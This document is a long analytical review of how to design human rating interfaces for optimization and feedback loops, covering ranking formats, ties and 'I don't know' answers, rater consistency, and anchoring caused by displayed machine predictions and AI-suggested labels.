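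**Ties and "I don't know".** People recorded the most ties with the labelled ranking, perhaps just because it's easy to put two outputs on the same step and hard to set two sliders to exactly the same point. In the text task, people chose "I don't know" far more often in the strict ranking than in the ranking with ties, presumably because many of them thought two summaries were equally good and had no other way to say so.

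**Output quality.** The summaries got shorter over the rounds, but their overlap with a human-written summary did not improve significantly on any of four standard measures. The paper's text claims progress on one of these, ROUGE-1, but the p-value in its table is 0.495. In the photo task, four of five colour measures shifted steadily, so the photos changed in a consistent direction, which may or may not have made them better.

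Ou and colleagues' main claim is that the labelled ranking beat all the other formats on two measures. One is the scores that people gave. The other is learned utility, which is the quality that the optimizer inferred from people's comparisons. The results in their table support the claim for photos but not for summaries:

| Format and measure | Summaries, relative to labelled ranking | Photos, relative to labelled ranking |
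|---|---|---|
| Single slider, scores | Lower (p = 0.012) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Several sliders, scores | No significant difference (p = 0.169) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Pair, learned utility | Higher (p < 0.001) | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Strict ranking, learned utility | No significant difference (p = 0.780) | Lower (p = 0.032) |
| Ranking with ties, learned utility | No significant difference (p = 0.390) | Lower (p = 0.028) |

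For summaries, then, pairs did better than the labelled ranking on learned utility, which contradicts the paper's text. If the signs in the table mean the same thing throughout, the labelled ranking also produced longer summaries than pairs did, although the task was to shorten them.

**Satisfaction.** Participants answered four questions about the result, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 to 100. For summaries, the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives averages of 57 for the single slider and 64 for pairs and calls the difference not significant, but the table gives p < 0.001. The text also gives 74 for the ranking with ties, ten points above pairs, while the statistical model in the table implies 59 for the ranking with ties and 69 for pairs. For photos, the single slider and pairs did not differ significantly. Pairs and the labelled ranking did not differ significantly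 in either task, so satisfaction gives little reason to choose between them. However, photo raters felt that they gave clearer feedback with the labelled ranking than with pairs, by about 14 points out of 100.

### Why higher ratings are not fewer errors

Even the photo results don't show that the labelled ranking reduced errors, because a person who anchors on dull early photos will also give later ones high scores. The paper doesn't report whether people rated a repeated photo the same way or still preferred their final photo to earlier ones. Researchers might be able to check some of this in the logs, because the optimizer for pairs and rankings carried the best output so far into later comparisons.

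The scores are also hard to compare across formats. In the labelled ranking, "excellent" counts as 100, so a photo that someone would have given 85 on a slider might score 100. Learned utility also has no natural unit. Zhao and colleagues point out that comparisons alone give an order on an arbitrary scale. A higher number for one format could come from how the optimizer processes the answers.

The optimizers did differ. Ou and colleagues used one for the two slider formats, another for pairs, and a modified version of the pair optimizer for the three rankings. They say benchmarks ensured equal performance, but those in the appendix show only that each optimizer beat random search. The optimizers for pairs and rankings also discarded ties and "I don't know" answers. For the labelled ranking, the optimizer seems to have learned from the order of the outputs but not the distances between them,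 which are supposed to be the format's main advantage.

The paper ends with four guidelines, and the evidence for them varies:

- **Avoid single sliders in a loop.** This is reasonable because the scale can drift, although the extra rounds are weaker evidence than they look.
- **Use pairs when speed matters most.** The results support this fairly well. Pairs were quick, and for summaries they did at least as well as the labelled ranking.
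- **Use a labelled ranking when you can ask only a few questions.** Each answer does contain more information, but the labelled ranking clearly came out ahead only for photos, and on measures that may favour it.
- **Let people express indifference and "I don't know" separately.** The heavy use of "I don't know" in the strict ranking is a good argument for this.

### Comparing whole groups of outputs

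Each answer can also provide more information if people compare groups of outputs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface that does this for training simulated robots. The interface sorts short videos of the robot's behaviour into clusters and displays them on a circular chart. The user selects two groups, moves any videos that don't fit, and says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

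The system then turns this answer into pairs. If one group has five videos and the other three, it creates five pairs, so that every video appears at least once. The researchers also tried using all 15 possible pairs, but the robots often got stuck in mediocre behaviour. This is further evidence that comparisons derived from one answer are not as good as separate ones.

Ten people with at least a year's experience in reinforcement learning taught a simulated hopping robot to move to the right. Each person rated videos for 21 minutes on each of the two interfaces, and the system used their ratings to retrain the robot after every three minutes. The researchers could calculate which of two videos better met the goal, so the task had right answers.

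| Result | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong preferences | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Preferences collected in the same time | 100 (baseline) | 187 |
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |

The difference in errors is only two percentage points, and the paper reports no significance test for it. It might also come from easier questions, since users of the group interface picked about a third of their comparisons themselves and could choose obvious ones, such as a robot that hops against one that has fallen over. The robots did better with groups in seven of the ten cases, but the researchers say the sample is too small to claim statistical significance. The increase in the number of preferences is the clearest benefit, although participants found the group interface harder to use and more mentally demanding.

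The paper's headline figure, a 69% improvement in the robots' final performance, comes from a simulation. The simulated user chose groups by their true average rewards, which real users can only estimate by watching the videos. When both methods had the same number of preferences, the advantage over pairs was no longer significant (p = 0.08). Group comparisons that the algorithm chose without exploration by the user did worse than pairs (p = 0.04).

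### Ties and "I don't know"

Someone who sees two nearly identical photos can confidently call them a tie, while someone who can't read Japanese doesn't know which of two Japanese summaries is better. If the only buttons are "A" and "B", both people have to guess, and the system records their guesses as preferences.

Ties are informative if the model can use them. One simple method is to extend the formula for pairwise preferences from Brochu and colleagues. Suppose a person reports a tie whenever the perceived difference in quality is smaller than a threshold δ. If d is the true difference in quality, the probability of a tie is

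Φ((δ − d) / (√2·σ)) − Φ((−δ − d) / (√2·σ)).

If δ = 0.5 and √2·σ = 1, the person reports a tie 38% of the time when the outputs are equally good (d = 0), but only 6% of the time when they differ by 2. A tie is therefore strong evidence that the outputs are close in quality. If one is known to be good, the other probably is too.

An optimizer that can't handle ties has to drop them, as Ou and colleagues' did, or turn them into random choices. *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) tested random choices in simulations and explains that they can mislead the model about which settings are good. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lets people answer "equally good" instead of picking one. In its example, a person searching for the best avocado toast has to eat more toast for every comparison, so it is important not to waste an answer.

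Allowing ties can also stop people from reporting differences that aren't there. The translation systems in Song and colleagues' study were of similar quality, so one would expect many ties. When translators marked errors in one translation at a time, the scores tied in only about 7% of cases. When they were asked to choose the better of two translations, they declared a tie in 16% to 19% of cases. But people may also use a tie to skip a hard comparison, which hides small but real differences.

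It is less clear what an optimizer should do with "I don't know". Mikkola and colleagues note that a Gaussian process can represent the problem easily, because its predictions stay uncertain for outputs that people can't judge. But many optimizers deliberately explore uncertain regions, so they might keep showing people those outputs. Mikkola and colleagues propose that the optimizer learn to avoid such regions. Ou and colleagues suggest either avoiding them or, for creative tasks, exploring them more. Neither paper tests these ideas.

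In the meantime, designers should at least not record "I don't know" as a middling score. A rating in the middle of a slider can mean that the output is average or that the person has no opinion, and the optimizer will treat both as average.

An "I don't know" button helps only if people use it, and they may stop using it once an AI offers an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI tool nearly always got wrong.

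In one of the five experiments, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask it. In another, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76. When the advice appeared automatically, the share of declined answers fell from 35% to 1%. When people earned ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one, those with automatic advice still declined only 7% of the time, compared with 39% for those without AI.

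Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain this, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants couldn't easily tell that it was wrong, and following a normally reliable tool may have seemed sensible to them. The questions also had factual answers and did not form a loop, so the effect may be smaller when people rate photos or summaries by their own taste. Still, if an interface shows a suggested rating next to an "I don't know" button, designers shouldn't assume that people who rarely press the button are sure of their ratings.

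## Help users rate consistently from round to round

After their 3D modelling tool failed, Ou and colleagues proposed four changes to the interface in 2022:

- a timeline of saved results that the user can return to
- a notice of whether the system is exploring new settings or refining good ones
- an occasional repeat of an earlier output, to check whether the user still rates it the same way
- highlights on whatever has changed since the last round

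They didn't test any of these. Other researchers have tested similar ones, but mostly with people judging films, products or student applications rather than outputs from an optimizer.

### How each change could help or backfire

Ou and colleagues match the changes to three kinds of noise from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Suppose several teachers grade the same essays. Level noise means that some teachers are stricter overall than others. Stable pattern noise means that a teacher has lasting quirks, such as always marking down essays about sport. Transient noise comes from temporary circumstances, as when a teacher grades harshly because they are hungry. The book applies these categories to groups of judges, so they only loosely fit a single rater. In a rating loop, the closest thing to level noise is one person becoming stricter or more lenient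 over the rounds.

The timeline should reduce level noise by giving the user fixed examples to compare new outputs with. It may also ease loss aversion, because a user who knows a good result is saved has less to lose by trying a risky one. But a saved favourite can become an anchor. Someone who saved an excellent teapot in round two may rate a decent one 2 in round five, when they would have rated it 3 without the reminder.

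How much this matters depends on whether the optimizer uses the scores themselves or only their order. An optimizer that uses the scores will underestimate the decent teapot's settings. The one in the 3D tool used only the order, which stays the same if a user marks every teapot down by one point (unless several end up at the bottom of the scale). A steadier scale would therefore not have helped that optimizer much. The timeline would have helped it more if users had also ranked new outputs against saved ones. It also seems sensible to keep a few mediocre results on the timeline, so that users see examples from the whole scale.

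The notice is meant to reduce stable pattern noise. Users who know the system is deliberately trying something unusual may be less likely to judge the output by earlier examples. A notice might also have reassured the designers in Chan and colleagues' experiment who thought the optimizer was broken. But users could take "exploring" to mean "probably bad" and rate the output lower or look at it less carefully. The optimizer would then abandon settings it had barely tried.

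A Bayesian optimizer also often explores and refines at the same time, as when it chose brightness 8 in the earlier photo example. The message "This picture is brighter than any you have rated" would describe that choice better than either label.

Repeated outputs and highlights both target transient noise in ratings. Repeating an output can show that a rating depended on when the user gave it, but the repeat takes the place of a new output. Users may also recognise the repeat and copy their earlier score, which makes their ratings look more consistent than they are.

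Highlighting changes should prevent oversights, but it draws attention away from everything that hasn't changed. If the wheel already had a defect at the back in the last round, highlighting changes since that round would not mark the defect, but highlighting differences from the original model would. Users may need to choose which version to compare with. Ou and colleagues also thought in hindsight that users should be able to mark which part of a model led to their rating.

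### Reminders of earlier ratings

A rating scale that displays the user's own past ratings works much like the timeline. In *The Design Space of Opinion Measurement Interfaces*, Nobarany, Oram and colleagues (2012) first watched seven people rate films, restaurants and other things online. All seven referred to similar items or experiences to justify their ratings. One changed his rating of a film after rating a second film, and another gave a film a 6 because it fell between films she had rated 5 and 8.

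The researchers then built a ten-star scale that shows, at each level, a film the user has already given that rating. Over four sessions, on average 29 hours apart, sixteen people each rated 20 films with this scale and with three other interfaces: plain stars, a series of comparisons between two films, and a ranked list.

Ten of the 16 participants liked the stars with history best, and only one preferred plain stars. The history didn't slow people down, but it didn't significantly reduce mental demand, perhaps because it made some of them try harder. One participant said "it allowed me to care about my accuracy".

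To measure accuracy, the researchers showed participants summaries of their ratings from each interface and asked which best represented their taste. Stars with history did significantly better than the two-film comparisons, but not significantly better than plain stars. Nobody rated the same film twice with the same interface, so the experiment did not measure consistency. *Exploring the Design Space of Rating Interfaces* concludes more confidently that history helped people rate accurately, but it is an earlier draft of the same paper, not separate evidence.

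Nobarany and colleagues always presented plain stars before stars with history, so that the visible ratings wouldn't affect the plain ones. The precaution was sensible, but in taking it they conceded that seeing old ratings can influence new ones.

*Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* (Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues, 2013) examined consistency in a recommender system, which suggests items based on people's ratings. It tested two kinds of help, personalised tags that reminded users what an item was like and exemplars that related each new rating to the user's earlier ones. The results suggest that exemplars helped people rate more consistently and improved the quality of the data.

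This is the most direct evidence for reminders, but exemplars may work partly by anchoring people on purpose. If someone once gave a dull film four stars by mistake, and the scale now shows it as their example of a four-star film, they may give other dull films four stars too. Their ratings will then be consistent but misstate their taste. Letting users correct an old rating when it looks wrong should limit the damage. This is especially important in a rating loop, where the first examples come from rounds in which the system has little information about what the user wants.

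### Anchoring on one's own earlier decisions

People can anchor on their recent decisions even without a visible reminder. In *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022) looked for this effect in 26,174 decisions by 117 reviewers on applications to a graduate programme. They also ran an experiment in which 90 crowd workers read product reviews and made 3,570 decisions about whether the products interested them.

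The researchers compared a random order with three others, one that alternated strong and weak products and two that a learning algorithm chose. The algorithm estimated how strongly recent decisions were influencing a worker, then picked the next product to reduce that influence. The table shows how often workers' interest matched the review's star rating, which they couldn't see. The last column shows bias, which the researchers measured as the correlation between the number of decisions since a worker's last "yes" and whether they said yes again.

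| Order | Match on poorly rated products | Match on highly rated products | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 81% | 58% | −0.22 |
| Alternating | 84% | 74% | −0.20 |
| Learned, first method | 89% | 76% | −0.19 |
| Learned, second method | 89% | 71% | −0.15 |

Echterhoff and colleagues report overall gains of 3 percentage points for alternation and 7 for the learned orders. These are surprisingly small given the gains in the two middle columns, so the mix of products probably differed between the orders.

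The correlation can reflect differences in how strict workers are, as well as anchoring. If one worker says yes to half of all products and another to a tenth, both at random and regardless of their earlier decisions, the stricter worker has longer gaps between yeses and is less likely to say yes next. Pooling equal numbers of their decisions from long sequences gives a correlation of −0.22, the same as in the random order, with no anchoring.

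The negative correlation is also odd, because it means a yes was less likely after a long gap. In the paper's main example, a reviewer admits a borderline applicant after a run of weak ones, which would make a yes more likely after a long gap.

Agreement with star ratings doesn't measure accuracy well either, because someone who isn't interested in a highly rated cookbook hasn't made an error. For the admissions data, the standard was the committee's final decision, which depended partly on the reviewers' own recommendations. The study therefore measured agreement with other people, and it didn't test consistency because nobody judged the same item twice.

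The researchers also tried correcting decisions afterwards by letting a classifier overrule reviewers who seemed to be anchored. Agreement rose by about 2 points for admissions and 5 for products. But the printed formula can only turn a no into a yes, which doesn't explain why agreement on poorly rated products rose from 81% to 87%. Overwriting ratings also makes little sense when the goal is to learn someone's taste. The researchers also suggest flagging suspicious decisions for a second look, which is more suitable.

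Despite these problems, varying the order is easy enough to try. A loop that shows four outputs at once can shuffle them. A loop that shows one output at a time can break up a run of poor ones with an output the user liked earlier, which also serves as a repeat.

### Showing people how they have scored

An interface can also show people how their scores are distributed and which ones look inconsistent. *BiasEye* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents such a tool for screening student applications. A side panel shows statistics for all applicants and highlights the current one. The tool then trains a model on the reviewer's own scores, and a summary page marks applications whose scores differ from the model's predictions.

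Twenty participants each scored 40 applications, using the side panel for half of them. They then had 20 minutes to revise their scores with the summary page. The researchers analysed data from 18 people. They recorded how often people revised their scores and how concentrated the scores were, and asked people how consistent they felt. They couldn't measure accuracy because they had no reliable outcomes for the applications, and they didn't measure consistency by having people score applications again from scratch.

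People with the side panel felt more consistent. They revised their scores more often in the first stage, which the researchers interpret as greater awareness of inconsistency, and less often in the second, which the researchers interpret as a sign of fewer remaining inconsistencies. Both interpretations are plausible, but fewer revisions in the first stage could also have been taken as evidence that the tool helped.

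The side-panel group also gave strong applicants more similar scores, which could reflect a steadier standard or a failure to distinguish between them. This group had extra information about publications too, so the panel may not be the only cause of these results. The effect on effort is unclear, because Liu and colleagues say in their introduction that the added features increased cognitive load, but in their results they report a lower psychological workload.

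On the summary page, 13 of 19 participants left the first 5 to 10 applicants out when they trained the model, because they felt that their standards had been too lenient or too strict at the start. A rating loop could let users revise their first few ratings once they have seen a wider range of outputs, or it could give those ratings less weight. But showing users the model's predictions can sway their ratings. One participant raised a score because the model's prediction was much higher, even though he didn't understand why it was.

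### Measure noise by repeating ratings

A designer can measure the noise in a tool's ratings by having people rate some outputs twice. Suppose each rating is the person's true opinion plus a random error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent. Subtracting one rating from the other cancels the opinion and leaves the difference between the errors, which has variance 2σ².

If the differences between first and second ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the noise in a single rating has a standard deviation of 1.2/√2, or about 0.85 points. Averaging two ratings reduces this to 0.85/√2, or about 0.6 points.

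That much variation is large for a five-point scale. If one output is truly a full point better than another, single ratings put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging two ratings of each output reduces this to about 12%. Both figures ignore rounding to whole points.

The optimizer can use this figure too. In the photo example, the program treated ratings as exact, so changing the rating of brightness 6 from 4 to 2 lowered its estimate by two points. If the program assumed noise of 0.85, the estimate would fall by about 1.2 points, from 3.55 to 2.39. The program would still try brightness 10 next, so allowing for noise reduces the effect of a harsh rating but doesn't always change what the user sees.

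Noise also limits how well any model can predict a single rating. If the optimizer's typical error is 0.9 points and the noise in the ratings is 0.85 points, a better model would hardly reduce that error, but more consistent ratings would.

The repeat check has some limitations:

- **Memory hides noise.** If people partly remember their first rating, the two errors are not independent. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the same differences imply noise of 1.2 in one rating and about 1.0 in the average of two. Leaving several rounds between repeats helps.
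- **A few repeats give a rough estimate.** With ten repeats, a 95% confidence interval for the noise would run from about 0.6 to 1.5. With 30, it would run from about 0.7 to 1.1. Most users won't provide that many, so designers may have to pool repeats from several people, although some people are noisier than others.
- **Repeats take up space.** An average sequence in the 2022 lab study had about five rounds of four outputs. One repeat in every round after the first would use up 4 of those 20 places.

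If users compare pairs instead of giving scores, the designer can repeat a pair with the positions swapped and count how often the same output wins. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used its repeat test to decide which preferences to trust. Because people often reversed slight preferences, the paper tested AI models only on pairs in which someone had found one answer much better. This works for a benchmark, but a rating loop can't discard slight preferences so easily, because the differences between its outputs may all be slight as the outputs improve.

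Consistent ratings can still be wrong. The artist who gave all four wheels a 5 might well have given the same ratings again, because the tool would still have shown him the front. A bored user who gives everything a 3 is also perfectly consistent. When a task has a right answer, designers should check ratings against that answer as well as against each other.

### Tell a changed goal from noise

Averaging two ratings helps if they differ because of noise. If the user now wants something else, the average describes neither what they wanted before nor what they want now. The pattern across several repeats can help to distinguish the two:

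| Second ratings compared with the first | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Some higher and some lower, with no clear pattern | Noise | Average them |
| Nearly all lower, or nearly all higher | A stricter or more lenient standard | Rely more on comparisons within a round |
| Higher for outputs with a certain quality, lower for those without it | A new goal | Ask the user, then give older ratings less weight |

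One of the artists in the 2022 study stopped giving high scores because he had decided on a different objective. An artist might, for example, start to care more about how a model looks and less about how many polygons the tool removes. If that artist rated the same variants again, the detailed ones would gain points and the heavily simplified ones would lose them, whereas random errors would be unlikely to correlate with the number of polygons.

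Results from only a few repeats can still be misleading. If differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the average difference across four repeats has a standard error of 0.6. An average drop of half a point could easily be chance, but a drop of 1.5 points probably isn't.

It's often simpler to ask users whether their goal has changed. An interface could include a button for "I'm looking for something different now", or let users mark what they liked or disliked about an output. If those marks shift from the outline of a model to its edges, the goal may have changed. But people's explanations aren't fully reliable. Wu's participants explained choices they hadn't made.

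What someone wants can also depend on the task. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people used a generative interface in six or seven sessions over three to four days. One of them used it both to help a child write a pitch and to work out how badly US bonds could do. Some of the participants' preferences about how the interface should ask for their input settled quickly, while others kept varying with context. The sample is tiny, but it makes sense to keep ratings from different tasks separate until there is evidence that they agree.

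### When to stop

Most loops end when the user is satisfied, but users have different standards. *The Impact of Expertise in the Loop for Exploring Machine Rationality* (Ou, Mayer and Butz, 2023) studied 60 people, 20 for each of three tasks: summarising news articles, improving the colours of photos and simplifying 3D models. In each round, participants rated four outputs with a labelled ranking. They could stop from the fifth round on and had to stop after the 20th. The researchers divided each group of 20 into novice, intermediate and experienced participants, based on their skills and work history.

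Satisfaction fell as experience rose (p = 0.001). Automatic measures of quality showed almost no significant differences between novices and experienced participants. The researchers conclude that novices can reach expert-level results and finish faster, but there are reasons to doubt this:

- "Experienced" only meant more experienced than the other participants. Nobody in the photo or 3D group called themselves an expert, and nobody in the 3D group had as much as a year of work experience in the field.
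- Experienced participants went through significantly more rounds only in the photo task (p = 0.008). The difference was nowhere near significant for summaries (p = 0.95) or 3D models (p = 0.75).
- Each subgroup had only six or seven people, so the lack of a significant difference in quality doesn't show that quality was equal.

The outputs also barely improved with more rounds. People's scores rose by 0.002 per round on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.04 over 20 rounds. The length of the summaries and their overlap with human-written ones did not improve significantly. If later rounds add so little, people can stop early without losing much, whatever their expertise.

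A satisfied novice may have a good result or may have missed flaws, so it's worth prompting them to inspect the result before they finish, for example by rotating a 3D model. An experienced user who keeps going may care about something the optimizer can't change. Ou and colleagues similarly suggest that dissatisfied experts can show designers where the underlying system falls short. Manual controls would probably help these users more than another ten rounds.

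The system could also suggest when to stop by comparing new outputs with the best one so far. Single ratings are too noisy for this. If the best output has two ratings, a new one has one, and the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.85, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 1.0, so a new output that scores a point higher may be no better.

A more reliable method would be to show the best output so far next to the most promising new one, without labels and in random order. If the old output wins three rounds in a row, the system could suggest stopping. This would happen by chance one time in eight if the outputs were equally good, so the user should be free to continue. The rule is untested, and it should not apply in the first few rounds, when the optimizer has little data. In the 2022 lab study, at least 24 sequences ended within three rounds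 without a satisfactory result. A notice that the system is still learning what the user likes might have persuaded some of those people to continue.

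## Decide whether and how to show the machine's suggested rating

A Bayesian optimizer predicts a rating for each output before the user sees it, so an interface could easily display that prediction next to the output. Streaming services similarly show customers how much they will probably like a film. When users rate the output, their ratings tend to move towards the displayed prediction.

### How a displayed score contaminates ratings

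In the earlier photo example, the program predicted a rating of 3.7 for brightness 8. Suppose the user would have given that picture a 2, but gives it a 2.6 after seeing the prediction. The optimizer now overestimates how much the user likes bright pictures. The prediction also looks more accurate than it was, because the error appears to be 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on how a recommender system's predicted ratings influence the ratings users give. These systems treat a rating as the user's own opinion of a film or song, although it partly reflects the earlier prediction. This makes the training data worse and makes the system look more accurate than it is. It also lets companies manipulate ratings, for example by inflating the predictions for products they want to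 sell.

The error would shrink if the user kept rating the same picture, because each new prediction would be closer to the user's real opinion. But most loops collect only one rating per output, and the optimizer also uses that rating to estimate ratings for similar settings.

### Measure anchoring by changing the displayed score

A designer can measure this effect by changing some of the displayed scores and seeing how far the ratings follow:

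anchoring = change in the average user rating / change in the displayed score.

A result of 0 means the displayed score has no effect on ratings, and 1 means ratings move as far as the score does. Checking whether ratings resemble the displayed scores is not enough, because a good prediction will be close to the user's rating even if the user ignores it.

For example, suppose a photo program has 300 pictures with an average predicted rating of 3.0. It randomly picks 100 pictures and adds one star to the predicted rating it displays, randomly picks another 100 and subtracts one star, and shows the real prediction for the rest.

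| Displayed score | Average displayed score | Average user rating |
|---|---|---|
| One star lower | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Unchanged | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| One star higher | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Between the first and last rows, the displayed scores differ by two stars and users' ratings by 0.8, so anchoring is 0.8/2 = 0.4. Anchoring is 0.5 when the displayed score is raised and 0.3 when it is lowered, so raising the score shifts these users' ratings more than lowering it does.

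This measure is especially useful for matters of taste because nobody has to know the right rating. But it requires showing people false scores, so designers should limit it to a short test, tell participants afterwards, and keep the affected ratings out of the training data. They should also avoid scores near the ends of the scale, since a 4.6 can't go up by a full star.

According to Adomavicius and colleagues' review, changing a displayed score by one star shifts ratings by about 0.35 stars on average. Researchers have found the effect with films, TV shows, songs and jokes. It occurs even when people rate something they have just watched or heard, so poor memory can't fully explain it. Average ratings from other users have about as much influence as personalised predictions, and showing both together does not add to the effect.

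In experiments where people named their own price for songs, an extra star in the displayed score also raised the amount they were willing to pay by almost 20%, even when they had to listen to a sample first.

These experiments resemble a rating loop more closely than most research on AI advice does, because they concern the ratings that a system learns from. However, they mostly measured immediate effects. The review lists as an open question how the bias develops over repeated rounds.

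### Which displays cause less anchoring

In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) tested whether a different display could prevent the problem. Participants rated jokes after seeing scores in one of seven formats. Some scores were artificial and unrelated to the participant's taste, while others were real predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered by one star. For comparison, participants also saw some unaltered predictions and rated some jokes without any score.

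For jokes without a displayed score, the average prediction and the average rating differed by only 0.005 stars. The table shows anchoring for the perturbed scores, calculated as half the difference between ratings given after raised scores and those given after lowered scores.

| Display | Anchoring |
|---|---|
| Binary | 0.22 |
| Graphic, vague | 0.24 |
| Graphic, precise | 0.25 |
| Stars with a number | 0.30 |
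| Stars only | 0.34 |
| Number, vague | 0.39 |
| Number, precise | 0.40 |

Graphic displays, such as a bar that runs from "hate it" to "love it", caused significantly less anchoring than numbers, but every display still biased the ratings. Artificial scores produced the same general pattern. If a prediction is 1.7 stars too high, a precise number would raise the user's rating by about 0.7 stars and a vague graphic by about 0.4.

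Jesse Bockstedt, one of the researchers, says in Emory Business' *Online ratings systems shouldn’t just be a numbers game* (2020) that removing numbers or making them less specific considerably reduced the bias. The results for perturbed scores support only the claim about removing numbers, because vague and precise displays did not differ significantly. Replacing a number with stars may also not be enough, since neither star display did significantly better than a precise number.

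The binary display had the least anchoring, but it gives users less information. If it works like a thumbs up or down, raising a score from 3.4 to 4.4 may not change what the user sees.

A second experiment varied both how participants gave their own ratings and how they saw the system's score. It again used perturbed scores to calculate anchoring.

| System's score | User's rating | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|
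| Graphic | Numeric | 0.25 |
| Numeric | Graphic | 0.28 |
| Graphic | Graphic | 0.35 |
| Numeric | Numeric | 0.39 |

Showing the system's score in the same format as the user's rating scale significantly increased the bias, but whether the score was numeric or graphic made no significant difference. This casts some doubt on the advantage of graphics in the first experiment, where participants rated jokes on a numerical five-star scale. Graphic displays may have done well there partly because they looked different from that scale. Adomavicius and colleagues also call the effect of graphics "less stable" than the effect of matching.

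If a loop has to show a score, the display should therefore look different from the user's rating control. Changing the display is better than changing the control, because replacing a five-point scale with a thumbs up or down would give the optimizer less information. Using different formats doesn't eliminate the influence, though. In the song experiments, the scores still influenced people who saw them as stars and answered in cents.

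It may be better to show no score. *Effects of personalized and aggregate top-N recommendation lists on user preference ratings* (2021) reports three laboratory experiments by the same group in which lists of recommended items did not detectably bias ratings unless they included predicted ratings. An optimizer can use its predictions to choose which pictures to show without displaying the numbers. That is the best default for matters of taste, because users can judge a picture without seeing its predicted rating.

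### Why correcting ratings afterwards works poorly

Even if a displayed score shifts ratings by a known amount, the shift can be hard to subtract later. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) tried an algorithm for this and found the approach "very problematic", probably, the paper suggests, because anchoring differs greatly between users and between items.

In a simple model of anchoring, the rating someone reports is a weighted average of the rating they would give without a suggestion, t, and the displayed score, s. The reported rating is then r = (1 − a)t + as, where a is the strength of anchoring. Solving for t gives the corrected rating, t = (r − as)/(1 − a).

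For example, Ana and Ben would each give a picture a 2 on their own, but the program displays a 4. Ana ignores the display (a = 0) and reports a 2. Ben follows it closely (a = 0.7) and reports a 3.4. The designer knows only the average anchoring, 0.35, so the correction uses that value for both.

| | Real opinion | Reported rating | Corrected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Ben | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
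| Average | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

The corrected average is exactly right, but both corrected ratings are wrong by 1.1 points. Ana's rating was fine before the correction. The correction might be acceptable for estimating how popular a picture is, but not for learning what Ana likes.

Estimating a separately for each person would fix this in theory, but the estimates would be very rough. Suppose each rating contains noise of 0.85 points, as in the earlier example of repeated ratings. With ten raised and ten lowered scores per person, a 95% confidence interval for that person's anchoring would extend about 0.37 in either direction, even if all the pictures were equally good. The correction also divides by 0.65, which increases the noise from 0.85 points to 1.3.

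The 2022 review is slightly more positive and says that some later corrections "show promise". It describes a 2017 method that improved predictions by assuming that people move towards earlier ratings close to an item's quality and away from those far from it. Nobody had confirmed this behaviour in a controlled experiment. If people do behave this way, the simple formula above would make some ratings worse, because it assumes that people always move towards the displayed score.

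Prevention avoids these problems. If the user never saw a score, there is no shift to estimate.

### How suggested labels change answers

Suggestions can also be labels, such as tags for the topics in a text. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared four ways of collecting such tags. Crowd workers labeled 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about health and COVID-19 vaccines, choosing from 20 tags such as "Not wanting to get the virus" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people annotated each quote in each condition. The suggestions came from OpenAI's GPT-4.

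| Condition | Average time per quote |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 54 seconds |
| Suggested tags listed below the quote | 78 seconds |
| The same list, marked as coming from AI | 79 seconds |
| Suggested tags highlighted among the answers | 66 seconds |

Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on the format. All five chose 8% of the tags without suggestions and 38% when the interface highlighted them, the highest share of the three formats.

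Everyone who saw suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, so the times don't show that suggestions themselves slow people down. This extra question was the same in all three formats, so highlighting probably saved time compared with a list.

People who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on test questions with clear answers. Overall, 11.6% of responses to those questions were wrong.

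It's less clear whether the suggestions made the labels worse. The tags were partly a matter of interpretation, and annotators without suggestions often disagreed with each other. With 20 tags to consider, those annotators may also have missed some that GPT-4 found. Suggestions strongly changed people's answers in the experiment, but measuring over-reliance would require comparing those answers with expert labels.

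Labelling the tags as AI-generated made little difference to how helpful people rated them, and people still accepted a high share of them. In another experiment, the AI label made people less likely to correct some errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise with a wrong suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw a checklist that made it clear the right grade was 8, and others saw one that made it clear the right grade was 2. The suggestion was labelled as coming from either a colleague or an AI.

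When the suggested grade was too low, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.4 points if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. Adjusted for differences between teachers, the error was an estimated 0.3 points, or 22%, larger with the AI's suggestion. When the suggested grade was too high, the source made no significant difference.

Goulas and colleagues explain the result mainly by how competent the AI seemed. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. The experiment also had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of the remaining error came from anchoring. Designers have good reasons to tell people that a suggestion comes from AI, but they shouldn't expect the label to make people check it more carefully.

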